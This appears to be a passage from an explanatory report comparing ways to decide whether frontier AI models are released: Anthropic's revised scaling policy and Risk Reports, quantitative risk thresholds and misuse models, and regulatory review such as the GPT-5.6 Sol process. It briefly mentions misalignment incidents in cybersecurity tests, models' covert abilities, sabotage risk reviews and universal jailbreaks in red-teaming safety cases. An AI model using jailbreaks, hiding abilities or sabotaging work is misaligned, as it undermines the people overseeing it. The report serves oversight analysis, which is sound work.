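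The company gave two further reasons. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but the test results were too ambiguous to make a strong public case, and the political climate had turned against regulation. It also doubted that it could meet the highest standards alone, citing a report by the research organisation RAND that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

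The collective action argument depends on how competitors would respond to a pause, which a company can't find out without pausing. Anthropic assumes that they would mostly carry on. Williams and Freund agree that the problem is real, but point out that a pause would credibly show that the company took the risks seriously, and might push others to act.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to keep its protections against known chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now. Security that could stop a hostile state from stealing a model is only a recommendation. The policy still has thresholds, but when a model reaches one, the main recommendation is that the developer make "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm is unlikely or has not become significantly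 more likely.

### Risk Reports and who approves them

Anthropic makes its own argument in Risk Reports, which it must publish every three to six months. Each report covers all of the company's public models and any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports.

For each threat, Anthropic must explain how the harm could happen, what its tests found, which protections are in place and how well they work. It must then assess the residual risk, discuss whether it has crossed the relevant thresholds, and give an overall assessment. The policy also requires a risk-benefit determination explaining whether the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why. Finally, Anthropic must review changes to its protections, goals it missed and models it deployed internally between reports, and consider whether those deployments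 still look reasonable.

A Risk Report is a case for Anthropic's activities as a whole, and a new model can come out between reports. If that model is significantly more capable than those the company has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases the model. For an internal model with significantly greater risks, it has 30 days after recognising those risks to publish the analysis. The public may therefore see the case for internal use only after staff have started using the model.

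Anthropic's experts draft each report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and deployment. They share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, but neither body has to approve an ordinary report.

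The process changes if Anthropic relies on marginal risk, because this reasoning can justify too much. Suppose five companies sell similar models and together create a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe. If one company withdrew, most attackers would switch to another model, and the chance might fall to 4.8 per cent. Each company could truthfully say that its own model adds only 0.2 percentage points. If all five went ahead for that reason, the public would still face a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe.

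Anthropic must add further analysis if it judges that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high and justifies going ahead partly on marginal risk. It has to:

- compare its models and protections with those of relevant competitors
- explain how the comparison affected its assessment
- describe the benefits of keeping its models available or making more advanced ones
- report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

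If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. This check is useful because a company that wants to keep up with its competitors will be tempted to argue from marginal risk. But the policy leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, so the same person who approves the ordinary reports would decide when a partial role becomes a major one.

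In the policy, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations where competition is less of an obstacle. The first is when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all its competitors at that level can make such an argument and its own protections are worse than theirs. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether it is in either situation.

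### From a test score to "very low" risk

The February Risk Report also considered whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. The concern was that very fast progress could upset the balance of power between countries, or produce dangerous systems before anyone was ready for them. Anthropic reached its conclusion in these steps:

| Step | What Anthropic reported | Where judgement enters |
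|---|---|---|
| Test score | 0.613 on tasks that researchers had worked on in the past; a score below 0.6 would have ruled out the ability of an entry-level researcher | The designer of the tests chose 0.6 |
| Staff survey | None of 16 technical staff thought the model would probably be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools | Anthropic chose whom to ask, and they gave their opinions |
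| Pace of progress | Fairly steady over the past year or so, with low confidence | Anthropic chose how to compare different kinds of improvement |
| Capability | Far from able to automate research fully | Anthropic gave the survey more weight than the test score |
| Risk | "Very low" | Anthropic inferred a small chance of catastrophe from limited ability |
| Benefit | Continued development and deployment are worth the risk | Anthropic decided which benefits to count |

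Since the model had passed the 0.6 mark, the test could no longer rule anything out, and the argument depended mostly on the survey. It is reasonable to give weight to people who work with the model, because they notice failings that short tasks miss. They said the model could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. But the survey covered only 16 people, all of them worked for the developer, and some of their experience was with earlier versions of the model. Their estimates of the productivity gain ranged from 30 to 700 per cent. In a note that month about an older research threshold, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

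The finding that Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold is still well supported. The threshold was the ability to automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams, and a model that can't replace one junior researcher is well short of that. The further conclusion that the risk is "very low" is less well supported, because it assumes that a model below the threshold could not speed up research enough to be dangerous.

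The risk-benefit determination is the weakest part. Anthropic wrote that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because it kept the company able to do beneficial things. This is mainly an argument for Anthropic's existence, and it would support almost any release that helped the company stay competitive. To justify releasing a particular model, Anthropic would need to compare the release with realistic alternatives, such as waiting three months or giving fewer people access.

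The evidence on automated research soon changed. In August, Anthropic wrote that it was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model called Model 2 because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in ability. Anthropic had no plans to release the model at the time, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

By then Anthropic had also revised the threshold. Under version 3.4, the company reaches it if its models could replace all of its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and the automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, so progress at double speed would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year.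 Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the speed of progress.

Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic announced on 10 November, in an amended prospectus, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two findings are compatible because the policy refers to a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. But the distinction may affect whether Anthropic must get an outside review. It must get one when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that crosses this threshold, and a finding about future models may not count. If it doesn't, Anthropic would have to get a review only if the Trust asked for one.

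### Broken promises and wide discretion

Many people had understood the old policy as a promise to pause if Anthropic could not make its models safe enough, and some lost trust in the company when it dropped that promise. One reply is that the promise was always conditional. A footnote in the policy's second version allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund accept this but note that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and did not correct it. Their complaint is fair, since the promise was in the policy's opening sentence and the exception was in a footnote.

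Williams and Freund still prefer the new version to the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and either paused and fallen behind, or used the exception, which would have given it a reason to understate its marginal risk. They think it is better for the company to be open about what it will really do. That is a good argument against keeping the old wording, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic promised so little in its place. Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing for Anthropic's safety goals, or board approval for any model above a certain level of capability. Neither would have required competitors to cooperate.

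The other main objection is that Anthropic both writes the case and decides whether it is convincing. "A strong argument" has no fixed meaning, and the company acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment. Its policy also sets no level of risk that would always stop a release, and advocates of numerical limits want to add one.

Anthropic has at least used its reports to publish unwelcome findings. In the risk report for Mythos Preview, it rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and admitted to errors that would be unacceptable with more capable models. In its August report, it raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" after incidents in its cybersecurity tests. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Zvi Mowshowitz says he was wrong to doubt the value of these reports, because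 Anthropic disclosed a lot that it did not have to.

The arguments have also become easier to examine. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its case on misalignment as eight numbered claims, one of which is that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Outside evaluators have begun to check the reasoning. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but wanted more analysis in places. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked only from the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication.

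It is harder to tell how much the ratings affect decisions. Anthropic repeated the worse rating for misalignment in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a model it released to the public. A "low" risk may well be acceptable, but the policy doesn't specify which rating would be unacceptable.

At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company had said in April that it could pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even if its policy did not require it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), explains the thinking in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that developers need to slow down enough to steer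 it safely.

The pause is good evidence that a company can use its discretion to be cautious, even after dropping a promise to hold back. But Anthropic can also end the pause at its own discretion. Outsiders can assess that decision only if the company publishes its criteria for resuming, preferably before it has a model ready to release.

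## The view that estimated risk should be compared with a stated limit

People who favour risk thresholds want a government or developer to decide in advance how much risk would stop a release. The developer would then estimate the risk of releasing a model, and add safeguards or hold the model back if the estimate exceeded the limit. Anthropic's policy does not set such a limit.

The main argument is that capabilities matter only because they can lead to harm. A high score on virology questions does no harm by itself, so a capability threshold is useful only if it marks the point where serious harm becomes too likely. That point depends on how many people would misuse the model, what else they would need and how well prepared their targets are. A company that looks only at capabilities may restrict a harmless model or release a dangerous one. It may also tolerate far more risk from hacking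 than from biological weapons without noticing, because it isn't comparing them in a common unit such as expected deaths or financial losses.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives several examples of such limits in other dangerous industries. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. For UK nuclear plants, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. The Dutch nuclear limit is stricter for larger accidents. The yearly probability may be at most 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people and 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100. Some health systems similarly limit how much they will usually pay for a given gain in health.

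Regulators set these limits in advance, as developers do with capability thresholds, but let the maker choose how to meet them. This flexibility suits a field where the best safeguards keep changing.

### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues don't want to replace capability thresholds. They recommend using both, in this order:

1. State the acceptable risk.
2. Build a risk model, a calculation that traces the route from an AI model's abilities to harm.
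3. Use it to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back down.
4. Make that ability the capability threshold, and rely mainly on capability tests when deciding what to do.

They take this indirect route because testers can measure abilities much more reliably than anyone can estimate risk. Before a release, a developer could also compare an estimate directly with the limit, but only as one consideration among several. Even in step 3, they want the estimate to inform the choice of threshold rather than determine it.

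This would still improve on what developers were doing when the paper came out. They mostly asked whether a capability could lead to a catastrophe, and paid less attention to how likely that was.

A limit also needs to specify which risks it covers and over what period. A developer that accepted a 1 per cent yearly chance of disaster from each of ten independent threats would be accepting a yearly chance of almost 10 per cent overall. The US space industry once had separate limits for debris, toxic release and blast during a launch, each of 30 in a million, and replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period would fit the business cycle, but point out that a biological weapon might take several years to develop.

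For existing dangers such as cyberattacks, they prefer a limit on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline. The baseline is hard to choose because it is unclear whether it should include AI systems already in use. If it does, competitors can use one another's models to excuse their own.

### Recent models of AI misuse

Since 2025, researchers have built several risk models that could be used for step 2. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) asks how much more likely AI could make an epidemic started by one person or a very small group. The analysis starts from a possible trial result, in which AI enables an extra 10 per cent of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza. It also assumes that AI helps them plan an attack.

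Righetti's model has six parameters: the number of people of each type, the share who could make the virus, the share the authorities would stop, the share who would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die. The values come from past cases, comparisons with other fields, forecasts and interviews. On these assumptions, the number of people able to carry out such an attack rises from 89,000 to 981,000. Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) reviewed the work and gave their own estimates.

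*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a larger survey of 46 specialists and 22 general forecasters. Its questions covered any human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths and a different set of AI abilities, so its figures are only roughly comparable.

| Source of estimate | Yearly chance without the AI abilities | Yearly chance with them |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (range 0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
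| Righetti's reviewers, median | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Larger survey, median specialist | 0.3% | 1.5% |

Righetti's estimate of expected deaths rises from 2,000 to 14,000 a year if nobody adds further protections. Each figure is an average over many possible years, and in nearly all of them no such epidemic would happen. The estimates agree fairly well, but they all depend heavily on judgement because there are few attacks to learn from. The experts may agree mainly because they share the same assumptions.

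More data is available on hacking. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each, they multiplied the number of attackers, the yearly attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success. They first used threat reports and past cases to estimate these values for attackers using little or no AI. They then asked how the values would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular benchmark tasks.

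Nine cybersecurity experts answered that question for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. They discussed their reasons in a workshop, then estimated again. The researchers used Monte Carlo simulation, drawing thousands of random values from the experts' ranges to produce a spread of possible yearly losses.

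Breaking an attack into steps shows why separate ability scores can mislead. If an attack has four necessary steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 6 per cent of the time. If AI makes one step certain, that figure only doubles, but if AI raises all four steps to 80 per cent, it reaches 41 per cent.

AI available in late 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. For eight of the nine, the estimates came from a language model playing five different experts. In the scenario that humans also assessed, the humans expected much larger increases, sometimes more than ten times as large, so the simulated experts may have understated the risk in the other scenarios. The simulated experts also gave narrower ranges that left out some of the rare, very large losses in the baseline, which helps explain why the risk appeared to fall in two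 scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, which seems right.

Anterola and colleagues compared an estimate of expected harm with a limit. Their model starts from worldwide cybercrime losses of about $500 billion a year. They estimate that public access to an AI model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion. To keep the added losses within a limit of $1 billion, the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of its level under public access.

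The comparison is weaker than it looks because the two figures measure different things. The $1 billion comes from California's SB 53, where it refers to damage from a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. A yearly limit of $1 billion would rule out any model that increased cybercrime by more than 0.2 per cent. The calculation also leaves out any help that AI gives to defenders. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and are confident only that unrestricted public access would exceed their limit. For biological weapons, they judged the evidence too thin to support an estimate, whereas Righetti published one with a very wide range. Such a range is more useful than no estimate to someone who has to decide anyway, provided they don't treat its midpoint as a measurement.

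### From red-teaming to residual risk

These models mostly estimate what attackers could do with an unprotected AI model. To estimate residual risk, a developer also needs to know how much its safeguards would slow attackers down. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could estimate this. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

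The developer sets a limit, T, on the expected harm from novices who misuse the model, and then:

1. Experts write a set of requests that represent what a novice would need along one route to harm.
2. Red-teamers, whom the developer pays for succeeding, try to get the requests past the safeguards. The developer records how long each person takes and how many useful answers they get.
3. The developer adds the time a real user would lose to account bans, which it tests separately.
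4. Experts estimate how many novices try each year, how long they are willing to spend, how their chance of success grows with time, and how much damage a success would do.
5. The developer calculates the yearly harm with the protected model and subtracts the harm that would have happened without any model.

The yearly harm is aD∫p(t)f(t)dt, where a is the number of attempts, D is the damage from each success, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend. Safeguards change p(t). If a novice needs 30 days to reach a given chance of success with an unprotected model, and getting the same requests past the safeguards takes another 60 days, the novice needs 90 days to reach that chance with the protected model.

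Suppose ten novices try each year, and anyone who keeps going long enough has a 10 per cent chance of success. Half would persist for the 30 days needed without safeguards, but only one in ten would persist for the 90 days needed with them. The safeguards then cut the expected number of successes from 0.5 a year to 0.1. If the expected number without the model is 0.02, the model adds 0.08. The developer multiplies 0.08 by the damage from each success and compares the result with T.

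This is more informative than a refusal rate like the one OpenAI reported for Astra, which doesn't show how long a determined person would need to find a prompt that works.

The developer has to keep testing after release, because many more people will be looking for weaknesses. If the estimate is heading above T, the developer has one month to fix the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a method that makes the model answer any request as if it had no safeguards. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to pass the limit, so a one-month response was fast enough. That response would be far too slow for an attack that takes days, and they leave that problem open.

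The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes its calculation as a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs, and presents the method as one possible route to a decision, for developers to adapt. The calculation assumes, for example, that the number of attempts stays the same, although news of a jailbreak might attract more people. It also depends on the safeguards being in place for everyone who might misuse the model, so it would not cover Anthropic's contractors who used models with the biological filters off.

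### A worked example of the release rule

Suppose that releasing a model gains 1 unit if the model is safe and loses 99 if it is dangerous, while holding it back gains and loses nothing. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected gain from release is (1 − p) × 1 − p × 99. This is positive only if p is below 1/(1 + 99), so the limit on p is 1 per cent. In general, the limit is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss.

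Before testing, the developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the model is dangerous. Its test detects 80 per cent of dangerous models and clears 90 per cent of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, the results would be:

| | Test clears the model | Test flags the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Safe | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| All | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

If the model passes, the probability that it is dangerous is 20/830, or 2.4 per cent. This is about three quarters lower than before the evaluation, but still more than twice the limit. Release would lose 1.4 units on average, so a pass alone does not justify release.

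Now suppose that safeguards cut the loss from 99 to 19.8. The limit rises to 1/(1 + 19.8), or 4.8 per cent. At a risk of 2.4 per cent, release gains 0.5 units on average, so it is justified. The safeguards would not have been enough without the test, because the original risk of 10 per cent is above the higher limit. A better test could also have justified release without safeguards, if the delay was worthwhile, but it would have had to detect about 92 per cent of dangerous models.

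The answer depends heavily on the starting estimate. If the developer had started with 20 per cent instead of 10, the probability after a pass would be 5.3 per cent, and the developer should hold the model back even with the safeguards. Two companies with the same result on the same test and equally good safeguards could therefore be right, by their own estimates, to make opposite decisions.

### Objections to putting a number on it

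Nobody has a good way to choose that starting estimate. Nuclear engineers can list a reactor's parts and estimate how often each one fails. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, explains why this is harder for AI. General-purpose models can fail or assist an attacker in ways that nobody has listed. Databases of software flaws rarely record whether AI played a part in an attack. As more attackers use AI, estimating how much damage they would have done without it will also become harder. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) had a similar concern about biology, where results vary between settings and much laboratory skill is hard to measure.

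Attackers, unlike faulty valves, also adapt. If a developer blocks one route, attackers look for another, so last year's success rate may be a poor guide to this year's. Many risk models add to the error by treating their inputs as independent. Suppose two safeguards each fail 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail together 1 per cent of the time, but if the same trick defeats both, they fail together 10 per cent of the time. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be linked like this. Continuous red-teaming helps developers update the estimate when attackers change their methods, but it can't show which methods attackers will find next.

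A risk estimate can look precise despite being very uncertain. Righetti's range for the chance of an epidemic with AI help runs from 0.15 to 13 per cent a year. If the limit were 1 per cent, the central estimate would be at the limit, the low end would be far below it and the high end would be 13 times the limit. A useful limit must therefore specify which part of the range to compare with it. Requiring the high end to be below the limit would be cautious, but Clymer and colleagues warn that very conservative estimates may "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

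Companies would also have a reason to produce low estimates. In a model that multiplies six factors, an optimistic analyst who lowers each by 30 per cent cuts the result by almost 90 per cent, and each change could still look reasonable on its own. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate, external assessors to estimate each step, or having regulators check the work. Either measure would help, but would do little about the shortage of data.

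Even with good estimates, people would disagree about the limit. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a UK limit of 1 in a million per year for transporting dangerous substances and a Swiss limit of 1 in 100 billion per year for fixed installations and tunnels. These limits cover different activities, but they differ by a factor of 100,000, which suggests that AI developers can't simply copy a number from another industry.

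*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that if a release had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. An infinite loss would reduce the limit in the release rule to zero, so no test could ever justify release. But the same reasoning would forbid holding a model back if the delay had any chance of leaving the world less able to prevent a catastrophe, so infinite losses can't guide the choice. A separate limit on the probability of the very worst outcomes would avoid this calculation, but people would still have to agree on the number.

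The best reply to these objections is that a developer can't avoid making an estimate. A company that releases a model has in effect judged that the risk is small enough, whether or not it writes down a figure, and an unstated estimate is harder to correct. Readers who dispute an assumption behind a stated figure can recalculate it, which they can't do with a rating of "very low". In Anterola and colleagues' model, for example, about $50 billion of the $67.9 billion total comes from common crimes such as phishing, where defenders may benefit from AI too. A reader who thinks better defences would prevent half of this can recalculate the total as $43.1 billion, which is still far above the researchers' limit.

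That is a strong argument for publishing risk estimates, but a weaker one for basing deployment decisions on them. Such decisions also require a limit to compare the estimates with, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds no authoritative, universally accepted set of limits for advanced AI. The EU's Code of Practice asks developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what that is.

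In the meantime, Koessler and colleagues suggest that a developer whose risk estimate exceeds the limit should have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more thorough tests, possibly with outside evaluators. This requirement suits the current evidence better than an automatic ban, because an estimate that may be wrong by a factor of ten can still show which releases need a closer look.

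## The view that an outside authority should decide

People who hold the fourth view want a regulator, or some other body outside the company, to make the final decision on deployment. This goes further than sometimes requiring developers to notify a regulator, as Koessler and colleagues suggest. The view is about who decides, so it doesn't replace the other three. An authority would still need a way to decide, and could set capability thresholds, judge a written case or compare estimated risk with a limit. It would also face the same ambiguous test results as the developer.

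The argument for giving the decision to an outside authority is that a developer bears only part of the harm from a mistake. In the earlier worked example, releasing a model gained 1 unit if it was safe and lost 99 if it was dangerous, so release made sense only if the probability of danger was below 1 per cent. Suppose the developer collects the whole gain but bears only 9 of the 99 units, because a company can't lose more than it owns. The developer's own limit is then 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent. The model that passed the test in that example had a 2.4 per cent chance of being dangerous. On average, releasing it would gain the developer about 0.8 units but produce a net loss of 1.4 for everyone combined. Even a developer that estimated the risk perfectly would therefore have a financial reason to release it.

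An authority could also ease the collective action problem that Anthropic cited when it rewrote its policy, because it can impose the same delay on every company. Companies can't easily arrange this themselves. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, notes that some kinds of coordination between them are legally difficult without government support.

Makers of drugs and airliners run most of their own tests, but they need a regulator's approval before they can sell. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei made this comparison in June, arguing that the release of models that fail high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed". His argument carries some weight because his own company's models would have to pass, although strict rules can also suit large companies that can afford to comply. The comparison helps show why the maker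 shouldn't decide alone, but it doesn't show that a regulator would find the job easy. Drug regulators can look at results from trials in patients, while AI regulators would have to judge the risk of a catastrophe without an equivalent trial.

### Degrees of outside power

An outside body can have much less power than a drug regulator and still affect a release.

| Power | What outsiders can do | Main weakness |
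|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duties | Read the developer's policy and test results | They usually see the evidence after the decision |
| Mandatory audit | Check whether the developer follows its policy | The policy may be lax, and the audit may come long after a release |
| Government testing | Run their own tests before release | The developer can go ahead whatever they find |
| Power to delay | Hold a release for a fixed time or until they finish testing | Someone must still decide what happens when the time runs out |
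| Licensing | Refuse permission until the developer shows that the model is safe enough | A slow or mistaken authority can keep a useful model from everyone |

An authority with the power to delay a model's release has to justify holding it back, while under licensing the developer has to justify releasing it. Test results are often ambiguous, and in those cases the outcome can depend on who has to make the case.

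The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal for compulsory federal testing. Under the proposal, the evaluator could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. Such a test would have force only if the agency had enough staff and tools to keep up with every new model.

### What the laws require at release

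California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. By the time a large developer deploys a new advanced model, it must publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators, but nobody has to approve the report. If the developer breaks its own published framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only after the violation has happened.

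*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains why California chose this approach. Lawmakers risk locking in rules that don't work if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets the companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own safety practices, but it makes them disclose their evidence and gives officials some means of checking it. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

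New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Faster reporting helps officials respond to an accident but doesn't give them a say before release.

*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. Because the audits are not tied to model launches, a model could be in public use for most of a year before an auditor looks at how the company approved it.

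The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closest to a rule about the release decision itself. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For each systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, a signatory must say in advance how it will judge whether the risk is acceptable. It normally defines measurable tiers for this, based at least partly on the model's capabilities. It must also leave a safety margin for weaknesses in its tests and safeguards. It may develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must reduce them, for example by restricting or withdrawing the model, and assess them again.

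A signatory must therefore stop if the risk is unacceptable, but it writes the criteria and makes the judgement itself. It also sends a report on the model to the EU's AI Office, normally by the time the model goes on the market, so officials have no guaranteed time to read it first. The AI Act lets the European Commission act later by telling a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fining it for refusing. Recall can work for a model that runs on the developer's servers, but not for one that people have already downloaded.

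### The release of GPT-5.6 Sol

The US government delayed a major release in June 2026 without using any of these laws. It had for some time been moving towards testing models before release. In May, the Commerce Department signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary review of AI models. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary, officials would develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability and choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, and would work with officials to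 choose those partners. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that an earlier version had allowed 90 days for the review.

In early June, the Commerce Department also used mandatory export controls to cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disputed the order but had to take the models offline, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026).

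Later that month OpenAI showed officials what its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could do and explained its release plan. The government asked for a staggered release. OpenAI gave the government the names of a small group of partners, about 20 according to Quartz (2026), and then began a preview for them on 26 June. OpenAI described the process to Roytburg and Nolan as sharing names and getting feedback. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, described it as customer-by-customer approval and called the release the first launch of an advanced American model under a government-managed access list.

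OpenAI's framework had not required such a list. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that Sol had found bugs and components of an attack in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, but had not built a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed Sol below the Critical threshold. The company also said that benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model, and gave this as one reason for a phased release.

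OpenAI objected to making the government's process the long-term default because the process kept the best tools from users, businesses and people defending computer systems. It accepted the preview as a short-term step and the best route to a wide release, while working with officials on a repeatable process for later models.

The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then tested Sol. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the commerce secretary, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director were also involved. He described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve. OpenAI made Sol generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

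Axios's source said the administration had given OpenAI permission. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. The official was formally right, since the June order rules out mandatory clearance. But the same government had just forced a competitor's models off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as more than voluntary.

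Very few of the criteria were public. Outsiders could read OpenAI's thresholds and the test results it chose to publish, and argue about whether Sol had reached Critical, but they could not see the government's benchmark, the score that would cause concern or the reasons for accepting a partner. They also couldn't see which concerns OpenAI had resolved, so they can't judge whether those 13 days made the release any safer.

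A more formal process did not make the criteria much clearer. In August the leading companies agreed to a voluntary review framework at the White House, which the administration decided not to publish. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that present a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either term. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, appear to be outside the framework.

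The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for records on the government's AI testing framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration still declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, treats the framework as licensing in practice.

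### The proposals of autumn 2026

On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: controls on each model during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the rest. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Even if every signatory complies, the accord gives no outsider the power to delay a release.

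In the second of his essays on pacing, Amodei proposed legislation that would give outsiders that power. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, a commentary for investors, sets out most of the details:

- Developers would assess the risks of each advanced model when they begin training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could block a release or an internal training run.
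- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors do.
- After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. Parekh's companion piece (2026) puts the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days that Anthropic has adopted for itself.
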